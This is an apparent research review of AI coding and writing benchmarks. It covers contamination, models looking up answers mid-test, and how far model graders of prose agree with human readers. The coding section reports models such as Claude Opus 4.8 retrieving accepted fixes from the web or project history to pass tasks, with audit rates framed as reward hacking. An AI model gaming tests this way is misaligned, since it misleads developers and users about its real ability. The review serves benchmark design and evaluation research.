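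The effect seems to have shrunk over time. Wu and colleagues found a relative fall of 42.5% for a model from 2023 but only 5.2% for one from 2025. They conclude that newer models are better at solving bugs they haven't seen. This makes sense, since a model that can solve a task unaided gains nothing by remembering it. But neither study covers the models that now lead the benchmark. The top score on Verified had reached 97.0% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code.

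Developers sometimes correct their own scores for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* mentions that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect tasks from its headline figures. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it leaves each company to judge which tasks its own model has memorised.

### Finding the answer during the test

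Memorization seems to matter less on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model in OpenAI's probe reproduced a complete gold patch. But a model that can run commands and use the internet doesn't need to remember the fix. The project repaired the bug long ago, so the fix may be on the public web or in the project history that comes with the task.

According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, reported in May 2026 that Claude models were reading answers in this way. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark at the time. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, published a more detailed report in June. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and had no information about which had passed.

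In 57% of the attempts, the model found the accepted fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the attempts that passed.

Sometimes the model worked out that an answer must exist. In one task from a related benchmark, it tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq but couldn't, because the copy on the test machine already included the fix. The model inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and began looking for the fix.

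Cursor then ran SWE-Bench Pro again with the project history removed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Since 63% of its original passes involved retrieval, its score would have dropped to about 32% if it had needed every answer it retrieved. It apparently could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself, but looked up the answer anyway. The share of passes that involved retrieval therefore does not reliably show how much a score is inflated.

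Cursor competes with Anthropic and had a commercial reason to make Claude look bad, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on Pro in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain writes that Cursor does not treat Composer's ordinary Pro score as reliable. Cursor also has an interest in CursorBench, its private benchmark, which Jain recommends as less exposed to the problem.

Retrieval helped some models more than others. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro when Cursor blocked access to the answers, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. In Cursor's table for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of 18 model settings to last when Cursor blocked access.

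Scale AI has since found an effect of similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes are nearly 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, compared with the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

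### Are newer models more likely to look?

Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues, also at Scale AI, found the same trend at first, then a reversal. They audited passing attempts for clear evidence that a model had deliberately exploited a weakness in the test, most often by obtaining the reference solution.

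On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models had passed, the share with such a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5. The audit had found violations in Fable 5's passes on 12 of those 13, and Fable 5 probably passed those 12 only because it had looked up the answer.

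Luo and colleagues warn against crediting the drop to better behaviour, because they took their records from existing test runs in which access to the internet and to project histories varied. GPT-6 Astra may have retrieved nothing because no answers were within its reach.

The November study *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave models unseen problems in an environment where no answer could leak. Nearly every model still searched for an answer, mostly on the hardest problems, though the models differed in how often they searched and how far they went. An uncontaminated score from a sealed test therefore doesn't show that a model would have ignored the answer if it had been available.

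Gui argues that this behaviour is a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence. Developers train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, often on tasks taken from real projects. If the fix is available in the training environment, a model that finds it gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. This would explain why retrieval can vary between models independently of their ability. Still, watching models search doesn't show where they learned to do it, and Jain's suggestion that stronger models are more resourceful could also be partly true.

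### What the remedies cost

Artificial Analysis used a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks in its coding index for only about a month before it switched to DeepSWE. According to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it replaced DeepSWE with Cognition's FrontierCode in October and has used the 132 unreleased tasks of FrontierCode 2.0 since November.

Keeping tasks private makes both contamination and retrieval much less likely, while still letting models use the internet as they would in real work. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the tasks. Independent auditors found the lenient and mistaken tests in SWE-Bench Pro because its public tasks were open to anyone. With a private benchmark, readers have to trust its owner, and Cursor and Cognition both sell their own coding agents. Private tasks can also leak, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's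 servers requires sending the tasks there.

Fresh tasks don't have to be kept secret, but once a new model has trained on them, someone has to produce another batch. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder contest benchmark, received new problems every quarter until a last public set for July to September 2025. Anyone testing models from 2026 would have to collect later contest problems themselves. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add new tasks.

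New batches also tend to be small. A score of 17% on 110 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than most gaps between leading models. Because difficulty may vary between batches, a rise in scores from spring to autumn may be weak evidence of progress.

Sealing the environment takes the least work of any remedy for an existing public benchmark, and it leaves the tasks open to inspection. But it also removes documentation and other everyday programming resources, so part of a fall in the score may come from losing legitimate help. It is also easy to get wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which a repair blocked the route a model had used to reach protected material but left a readable copy elsewhere, which one of seven new attempts found. They recommend rerunning models after every repair and checking how they passed, instead of only confirming that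 the old route is blocked.

Artificial Analysis leaves internet access on and scores an attempt zero if the model retrieved the solution. For FrontierCode 2.0, a program scans the record of each attempt for signs of retrieval, and a model grader reviews doubtful passing attempts. Terminal-Bench is the other benchmark in the index with such checks. An attempt there can still count if the model read documentation, or if it searched for the answer without finding it and then solved the task itself.

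This keeps the test closer to real work, but someone has to decide where research ends and copying begins. Two members of Luo's team independently sorted 39 passing attempts into legitimate passes, deliberate violations and other undeserved passes, and they agreed on 31 (kappa 0.54). A model grader sorting attempts for a whole benchmark will also make some mistakes, and each pass it wrongly accepts or rejects changes the score.

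SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, combines a sealed environment with repaired tasks. Models can reach only their own developer's service on the internet, and a program grades each patch in a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so it did not achieve that score by looking up the fixes online. But Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes are older than the models. Some of the 99.4% may still come from memory, and sealing the environment does not help measure how much.

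## Do model graders agree with human readers about prose?

A test can check SymPy's repaired kernS function because each input has one correct output. A request for a comic scene narrated by a parked car has many good answers. A program can count the scene's words and check that it mentions a car, but it can't test whether the scene is funny.

Older methods compared a model's text with one a person had written for the same task. BLEU and ROUGE, developed for translations and summaries, count the words and phrases that two texts share. Two good stories may have hardly a phrase in common, unlike good translations of the same sentence, which tend to resemble each other. It is also easy to raise these scores without improving the text. In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated up to three paragraphs in each of 50 AI-written texts, and the average BLEU score rose from 24.7 to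 28.9.

Measures that don't compare a story with a model answer do no better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested seven, including the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a story's wording does not already appear in a huge collection of web text. The index's correlation with readers' ratings of creativity was 0.07, where 1 would mean the two rank the stories identically and 0 that they are unrelated.

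Expert readers can judge the parked-car scene, but they are slow. Feng and colleagues needed 36 experts and two months to rate nine models' answers to 221 tasks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) collected about 60,000 verdicts from model graders for $157. Benchmarks use model graders largely because they are faster and cheaper, so we need separate evidence of whether they judge well.

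Model graders seem to agree with human readers most on questions that are close to pass-or-fail, such as whether a text follows its instructions. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had human reviewers and a model grader compare 30 anonymised pairs of texts. Their agreement on which text followed its instructions better had a kappa of 0.54, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.08 for which text was the better piece of creative writing. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 30 pairs and one reviewer for each, but the gap between them is large.

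### Predicting votes on Reddit

A larger test, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses thousands of human judgments from Reddit. In the site's WritingPrompts forum, one user posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* pairs stories written for the same prompt and tests whether a grader can pick the one with more upvotes.

Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with close counts. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a grader could have scored well by picking the longer story. To prevent this, they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs of stories averaging about 550 words.

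The best grader without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 managed 70%, and a small Llama model 58%. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, so the popular story came first exactly half the time. A grader with no insight would therefore be right half the time, even if it always chose the first story. With chance agreement at 0.5, 73% gives

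κ = (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46

Fein and colleagues trained several small open models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. The best reached 78% agreement, or a kappa of 0.56.

These graders predict popularity on one forum, Reddit. One prompt asked for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the more popular answer, a singer finishes to thunderous applause and then pours out the shampoo. In the less popular one, Satan wins his last fight with God, and the final words move the scene to an asylum. A reader could easily prefer the second story and be wrong only about which one Reddit users preferred. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline, while many losers felt dry. They acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation can all affect the votes.

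Fein and colleagues wrote several sets of instructions for the graders and used whichever set worked best for each family of models. In some sets, they asked directly which story would get more upvotes, so the graders may have been told to predict popularity. A benchmark grader has to decide which story is better, which is a vaguer question.

Still, 73% is respectable, because Reddit's voters have different tastes and no single reader would side with the majority every time. In the comparison by Motwani and colleagues, any two readers agreed on 77% to 85% of pairs.

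The more serious doubt is whether the result carries over to AI-written stories, since people wrote all the stories in LitBench. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained grader to pick the best and worst for each prompt. 46 crowd workers compared the two and preferred the story the grader had rated best only 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the grader generalises. But the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to tell apart, and 56.4% is closer to the 50% expected by chance than to 78%. On four of five other sets of writing preferences, most of them largely AI-written, the same grader picked the preferred text between 47% and 54% of the time.

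### Pairs without obvious faults

Leading models rarely make grammatical mistakes or go off topic, so a grader that compares their writing has to judge style and imagination. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test only this ability. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every prompt, in genres from poetry to advertising copy. A filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish.

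The benchmark included a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. The length matching must have been fairly loose, because the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Ying and colleagues first tested reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train other models. Four of the standard kind, which read a text and output a number, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average (a kappa of about 0.05). Fourteen general models, used as graders without special training, averaged 53.9% (about 0.08). The reward models' figures are approximate because the published results give two of them identical English scores in seven of the eight groups of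 genres, which looks like a copying error.

Accuracy varied widely by model. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro picked the annotators' choice in 68.7% of English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 did so in 48.1% of English pairs and 42.0% of Chinese pairs, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80% of English poems and 35% of English scripts, although with only about two dozen pairs of each, some of that difference must be due to chance.

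Ying and colleagues also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. One of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did far better than the other graders, scoring 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50% and 63%. Ying and colleagues report that this kind of model reached 81.8%, but only RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did, and only in English.

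The result suggests that the annotators' preferences follow patterns that a grader can learn. It is much weaker evidence for Ying and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is the way to learn them. Among the general models they tested, those that reasoned did no better than those that didn't, and o3, which reasons at length, was one of the worst. In LitBench, training a grader to write an explanation before choosing reduced its accuracy from nearly 78% to 72%. Something else about the training of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B probably explains its success, but the comparison doesn't show what.

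The filter for obvious faults may explain part of the gap between 73% on LitBench and 54% on WritingPreferenceBench, but Fein and colleagues found that bad grammar and incoherence were not typical of LitBench's losing stories. The two tests also differ in who wrote the texts, who judged them and which graders they included. WritingPreferenceBench is the closer match for a benchmark that compares AI models, because AI models wrote its texts.

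### Full marks for every AI story

In both tests, a grader chooses between two texts. Many benchmarks also use scores, as EQ-Bench does in its first stage, and scores can fail in another way.

Tutone and colleagues collected 100 human-written stories from the WritingPrompts forum and had five models write 20 stories each for other prompts from the same source. Volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then rated the same stories, using a new conversation for each quality so that one rating could not affect the next.

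| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Grader, human stories | Grader, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers gave the two sets of stories similar ratings. The differences were statistically significant only for elaboration and authenticity, and both favoured the AI stories. The grader scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, a bias that may come from giving higher scores to prose like its own. On six of the eleven, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story 5 out of 5.

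The creativity marks can't rank the five models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the marks never vary and every model averages exactly 5.00. More stories wouldn't break the tie, because averaging only reveals differences that are already in the marks. It's also impossible to calculate how well the marks correlate with human opinion, because a correlation requires both sets of marks to vary.

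The instructions may have encouraged high marks because they defined 5 as clear, strong evidence of the quality, which any competent story might show. EQ-Bench's second stage avoids tied scores by comparing stories in pairs without allowing draws. But if a grader finds no difference between two stories, its forced choice is a guess.

The grader's marks for the human stories did vary, so Tutone and colleagues could compare them with the readers' ratings. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For surprise, tau was 0.01, meaning the grader's marks were almost unrelated to the readers' ratings. The highest tau was only 0.31, for elaboration, or level of detail, which is also the quality closest to something a program could count.

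Some of this disagreement comes from the readers. Each story received only about 2.2 human ratings, and an average of so few is too noisy for even an excellent grader to track closely. Most of the volunteers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some readers may have rated a mixture of human plot and AI style, which would make the human and AI stories seem more alike. The grader, Llama 3.3, is also an old model that no leading benchmark would choose today. These problems don't explain the row of perfect marks, but they may partly explain the near-zero figure for surprise.

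### How closely experts agree

If experts disagree about a text, no grader can agree with all of them. HoWToBench, a Chinese benchmark of 1,302 tasks in 12 genres, gives an idea of how often this happens. Feng and colleagues trained 36 experts on written guidelines and had two of them rate each text from 1 to 5. They report a kappa between experts of 0.71 for all the ratings and 0.56 in a separate analysis of graders, which leaves out the most constrained task (filling gaps in an existing text).

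The lower figure fits the open-ended writing in creative benchmarks and is a rough yardstick for a grader, though a grader can exceed it. Suppose two experts choose between pairs of stories and agree on 78% of them, a kappa of 0.56 if chance agreement is 50%. A perfect grader could agree with both experts on that 78%. On the other 22% it could agree with only one of them, so it would match each expert half the time on average. Its agreement with a single expert could therefore reach 78% + 11%, or 89%, a kappa of 0.78.

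A grader can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it is good at finding the view that most of them share. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar result. On 100 samples, human annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and a model grader agreed with their combined judgement 89.9% of the time. The grader's agreement was slightly lower than the humans' on measures of quality, but slightly higher on measures of diversity, where people disagreed more. Combining several people's judgements cancels some of their individual quirks, which makes the combined judgement easier to match. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

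How closely human readers agree, the standard for judging a grader, also depends on who the readers are. Experts who have practised with the same guidelines will agree more than strangers on a forum, and a grader that matches those experts has matched their guidelines. The graders that Feng and colleagues tested mostly fell well short even of 0.56. GPT-4o's marks for individual texts correlated very poorly with the experts' marks, while the graders' marks correlated with each other at above 0.5. Feng and colleagues suspect that the graders share biases.

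### From weak verdicts to a ranking

Yet GPT-4o ranked the nine models in HoWToBench fairly well. When it was given detailed instructions for each genre, its average marks for the models correlated at 0.89 with the experts' averages. Kendall's tau was 0.61, so GPT-4o ordered 7 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the experts.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that readers prefer model A's story to model B's in a share w of pairs, and that a grader agrees with the readers in a share a of pairs, whichever model they prefer. The grader gives A a win either by agreeing with readers who chose A or by disagreeing with readers who chose B. A's share of wins is therefore

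W = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a) = 0.5 + 2 × (w − 0.5) × (a − 0.5)

If readers prefer A 60% of the time and the grader is right 73% of the time, A wins 54.6% of the grader's comparisons. The grader's mistakes shrink A's lead by more than half, but A still comes out ahead, given enough comparisons, as long as the grader is right more than half the time.

A weaker grader needs more comparisons. Being 95% sure of putting A first would take about 65 pairs with human readers and about 320 with the 73% grader. With a grader that is right only 54% of the time, like the average in WritingPreferenceBench, it would take more than 10,000. EQ-Bench's 96 stories per model would be far too few, even though each story can be used in several comparisons.

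This assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that it favors B's style. When readers prefer A, it agrees 60% of the time, and when they prefer B, it agrees 92.5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 73% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.925). But A now wins only 39% of the comparisons, so B ranks first, and running more comparisons makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

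LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench measure accuracy on single pairs, which does not settle whether a grader can rank models. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *JuStRank* and test 48 graders directly on ranking. The graders marked the answers of 63 models to 500 general requests, and *JuStRank* compared each resulting ranking with one based on human votes. The ten best graders agreed with the human ranking at taus between 0.78 and 0.83. Some of these ten were small reward models that did as well as much larger general models.

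*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that if a grader treats every model the same way, its marks are enough to recover the correct order of the models when there are only two possible marks, such as good and bad. With three or more, they are not always enough. For example, a grader might give excellent stories high marks but mark decent stories almost as low as bad ones. A model that always writes decent stories could then rank below one that writes mostly bad stories and a few excellent ones, even if readers would rank them the other way round.

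Gera and colleagues' high correlations are also partly due to the variety of the 63 models. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about graders for search engines, a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems range widely in quality. A grader can reach one by separating strong systems from weak ones, even if it fails to separate the strongest from each other. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found a related problem with graders that compare every model with a single reference model. These graders ranked models well only within certain ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation was high.

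Han and Kim's study shows how much can depend on the choice of grader. Five model graders judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from nine models. The conversations were general rather than literary, and only one user had already voted on each pair, so low agreement on individual pairs is unsurprising.

| Grader | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in a different order (of 36) |
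|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Haiku ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did, even though its kappa was only 0.27. The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models, and Haiku needed no more than 25 verdicts to identify it reliably in 22 of them. Luna could not reliably identify the favourite in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results.

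The evidence for creative work is thinner and less encouraging. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared graders with human panels on marketing ideas. The correlation between the graders' and the panels' rankings of models was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the grader often changed the order. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) had a better result with long stories. Its grader put the three writing systems in the same order as readers did, although a random order would match one time in six. The grader's marks were about six points too high out of 100, and its correlation with readers on style and creativity was only 0.38.

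A benchmark's owner can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a grader is more like Haiku or Luna. Comparing its verdicts with a second grader's helps expose a bad grader, but two graders can make the same mistake. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on all 23 clear comparisons, including one that both got wrong. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human judgements for the task and using it to choose the grader.

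## What sways a model grader besides quality?

A model grader may favour the first story in a pair, the longer one, the one with more metaphors or the one more like its own writing. Benchmark designers can measure all these preferences and correct for some of them.

### The order of the stories

Some graders tend to choose the story shown first, and others the one shown second. To measure this, a tester shows the grader every pair in both orders. An unbiased grader should choose the story shown first about half the time. The distance from 50% is the grader's position bias.

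*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 graders using MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot answers that human experts had already compared in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing one position was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. The gap was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, and 19.2 points for the small open model Qwen 3 8B, which chose the same position about 69% of the time.

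The usual correction for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, as EQ-Bench does. If a grader picks the first story both times, each story gets one win and the bias cancels. But the pair then adds nothing to the ranking, so ranking with a biased grader takes more pairs.

Model graders tend to reverse their verdicts more often when the order of the answers is swapped if the choice is difficult. GPT-4o-mini did so on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and on 38.0% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. But two of the strongest graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

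### Repeatability and accuracy

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments, including repeated verdicts on the same pairs. On a repeatability scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the graders they tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. These two graders also had the strongest position bias.

The combination makes sense, because a grader that always picked the first story would give the same verdict every time it saw the same pair in the same order. High repeatability was also easy to achieve in this study because Norman and colleagues set the graders' temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. They cite earlier work in which graders repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

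Repeating a comparison reveals random variation, and swapping the order of the answers reveals position bias, but neither check shows whether the verdicts match the experts'. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict as the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. That was the highest kappa among the 21 graders. For all of them, kappa on a 100-point scale was between 33.8 and 41.3 points lower than the raw percentage.

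Chance agreement can't account for all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Even if a grader and an expert would agree on half of the pairs by chance, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap was only 6 to 21 points. High raw agreement on MT-Bench still overstates how well graders match experts, but the correction for chance is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

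A grader's rank among the 21 also depended on the benchmark. In Norman and colleagues' table, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a difference of 15 places, although their summary gives the largest difference as 14. The same model gave every AI story full marks for creativity in Tutone and colleagues' study.

Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51 and a tiny difference can change a grader's rank by several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. But the benchmarks also test different abilities. A grader can be good at spotting wrong answers in mathematics without sharing readers' taste in prose, so a high rank on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a model can grade fiction.

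### Length

Longer answers usually contain more information, and a grader may reward the amount even when the extra material isn't useful. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a model's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does depend on length. Their experiments indicate that length affects verdicts through the amount of information. Rewarding this is reasonable when grading an encyclopedia entry, but less so when grading a joke, which more information rarely improves.

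Norman and colleagues measured length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the grader's verdict. The correlations were below 0.011 for all 21 graders, which is practically zero, but they warn that they used only one set of grading instructions and one measure of the bias. A grader that ignored length completely might not match human taste, since the longer story had won in 65% of the Reddit pairs that LitBench started with.

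Designers can correct for length before or after grading. EQ-Bench does so before grading by cutting stories off at 4,000 characters. That is only about 700 words of English, so the grader compares longer stories without seeing how they end.

Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, corrects for length afterwards, and the same method works with a model grader's verdicts. The program that calculates the ratings treats length as if it were another contestant with a rating of its own. On the Elo scale, the formula becomes

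P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − g × d)/400))

where d is how much longer A's answer is and g is the number of rating points that each unit of length is worth. The program estimates g from the results along with the ratings. If 100 extra words are worth 10 points, a model that writes 300 words more than an equally good rival will win about 54% of the time. The corrected ratings leave out that advantage.

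The correction assumes that length has no value in itself. If a model writes longer stories because it adds a scene that readers enjoy, the correction may remove some of the credit the model deserves.

### Ornate prose

Graders can also mistake the surface features of literary writing for quality. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, tested this with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly strange versions by adding technical jargon, references to the body and film-noir atmosphere, then asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

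The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that every generation from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave higher ratings to near-nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that people are so different from models. Some readers admire prose they can't follow, and the report mentions no human ratings of the same sentences. Heilig also tested isolated fragments, and only with OpenAI's models. A grader that compares two whole stories has more chances to detect that one makes no sense.

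An example from Surge AI, a company that runs a rival writing benchmark with human judges, suggests this doesn't always help. The prompt asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model packed four metaphors into its first five sentences and followed the character through law school and a divorce. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a plainer story. Several expert judges unanimously preferred the plainer story, but EQ-Bench's grader preferred the ornate one.

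The grader marked the ornate story down on EQ-Bench's criteria against showy writing, but these penalties made almost no difference to the result. Gemini won by one plus for avoiding verbosity and by two for avoiding poetic excess. The ornate story won the other seven criteria by three to five pluses each, for a total of 28 pluses to 3.

Surge AI chose this example to promote its own benchmark. It also reports that EQ-Bench's grader agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which sounds like the lowest of several results rather than the average.

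### The wording of the instructions

A model grader's verdict can also depend on the prompt. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of creativity on sets of creative and uncreative examples from fiction, problem-solving and research ideas. Model graders gave inconsistent verdicts when the prompt changed slightly, and they favoured particular labels. For instance, a grader choosing between "creative" and "uncreative" might lean towards one of them regardless of the text.

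A benchmark designer can check whether the prompt's wording or labels sway the grader by rewording the prompt, swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change. Averaging over several wordings reduces the effect of any one of them. A single fixed prompt takes less computation and treats every model alike, but its quirks affect every score.

None of the other measures that Lu and colleagues tested was a dependable substitute. The Creativity Index separated creative from uncreative fiction but failed on problem-solving. The two groups of fiction were chosen to differ in creativity, and separating them is easier than ranking stories of similar quality. This may explain why Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings.

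Changes to the grader's prompt don't always affect the ranking of models. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users. When their graders marked each criterion separately instead of all together, the marks changed a great deal but the models stayed in much the same order.

### Preference for the grader's own writing

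In 2024, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reported that language models prefer their own texts to those of people and other models, and linked this to their ability to recognise their own writing. It also offered a simpler account, in which a grader has to mark an answer partly by answering the question itself and comparing the two. If the same model wrote both answers, they are more likely to match, even when both are wrong.

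A grader that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased toward them, since a strong model may have written the better answer in most comparisons. To measure the bias, researchers often look only at questions where the grader's own answer was the worse one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, so it might choose any wrong answer that looks plausible. To test this, they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only the extra votes that a grader gives to its own wrong answers compared with the other model's.

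Choosing its own wrong answers suggests that a grader favors itself only if it chooses other models' wrong answers less often. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, 5.1 percentage points less often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20.0 points more often than it chose those of other models.

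Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies with a total of 37,448 questions. Measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. The average slightly overstates the drop, because a figure that fell below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

Self-preference also fell less on more subjective tasks, by 79% on open-ended instructions compared with about 99% on the mathematics problems, and none of the tests used fiction. On writing benchmarks, if a grader likes a style that several models share, it will favour their texts as well as its own. The comparison subtracts that preference along with the confusion, even though the preference would still make a leaderboard unfair to a model that wrote differently.

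Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around a showerhead to clean it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

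Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model chose its own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its own answers. Several of the most capable models still showed strong self-preference. More capable models were generally no less biased than weaker ones, and were sometimes more biased.

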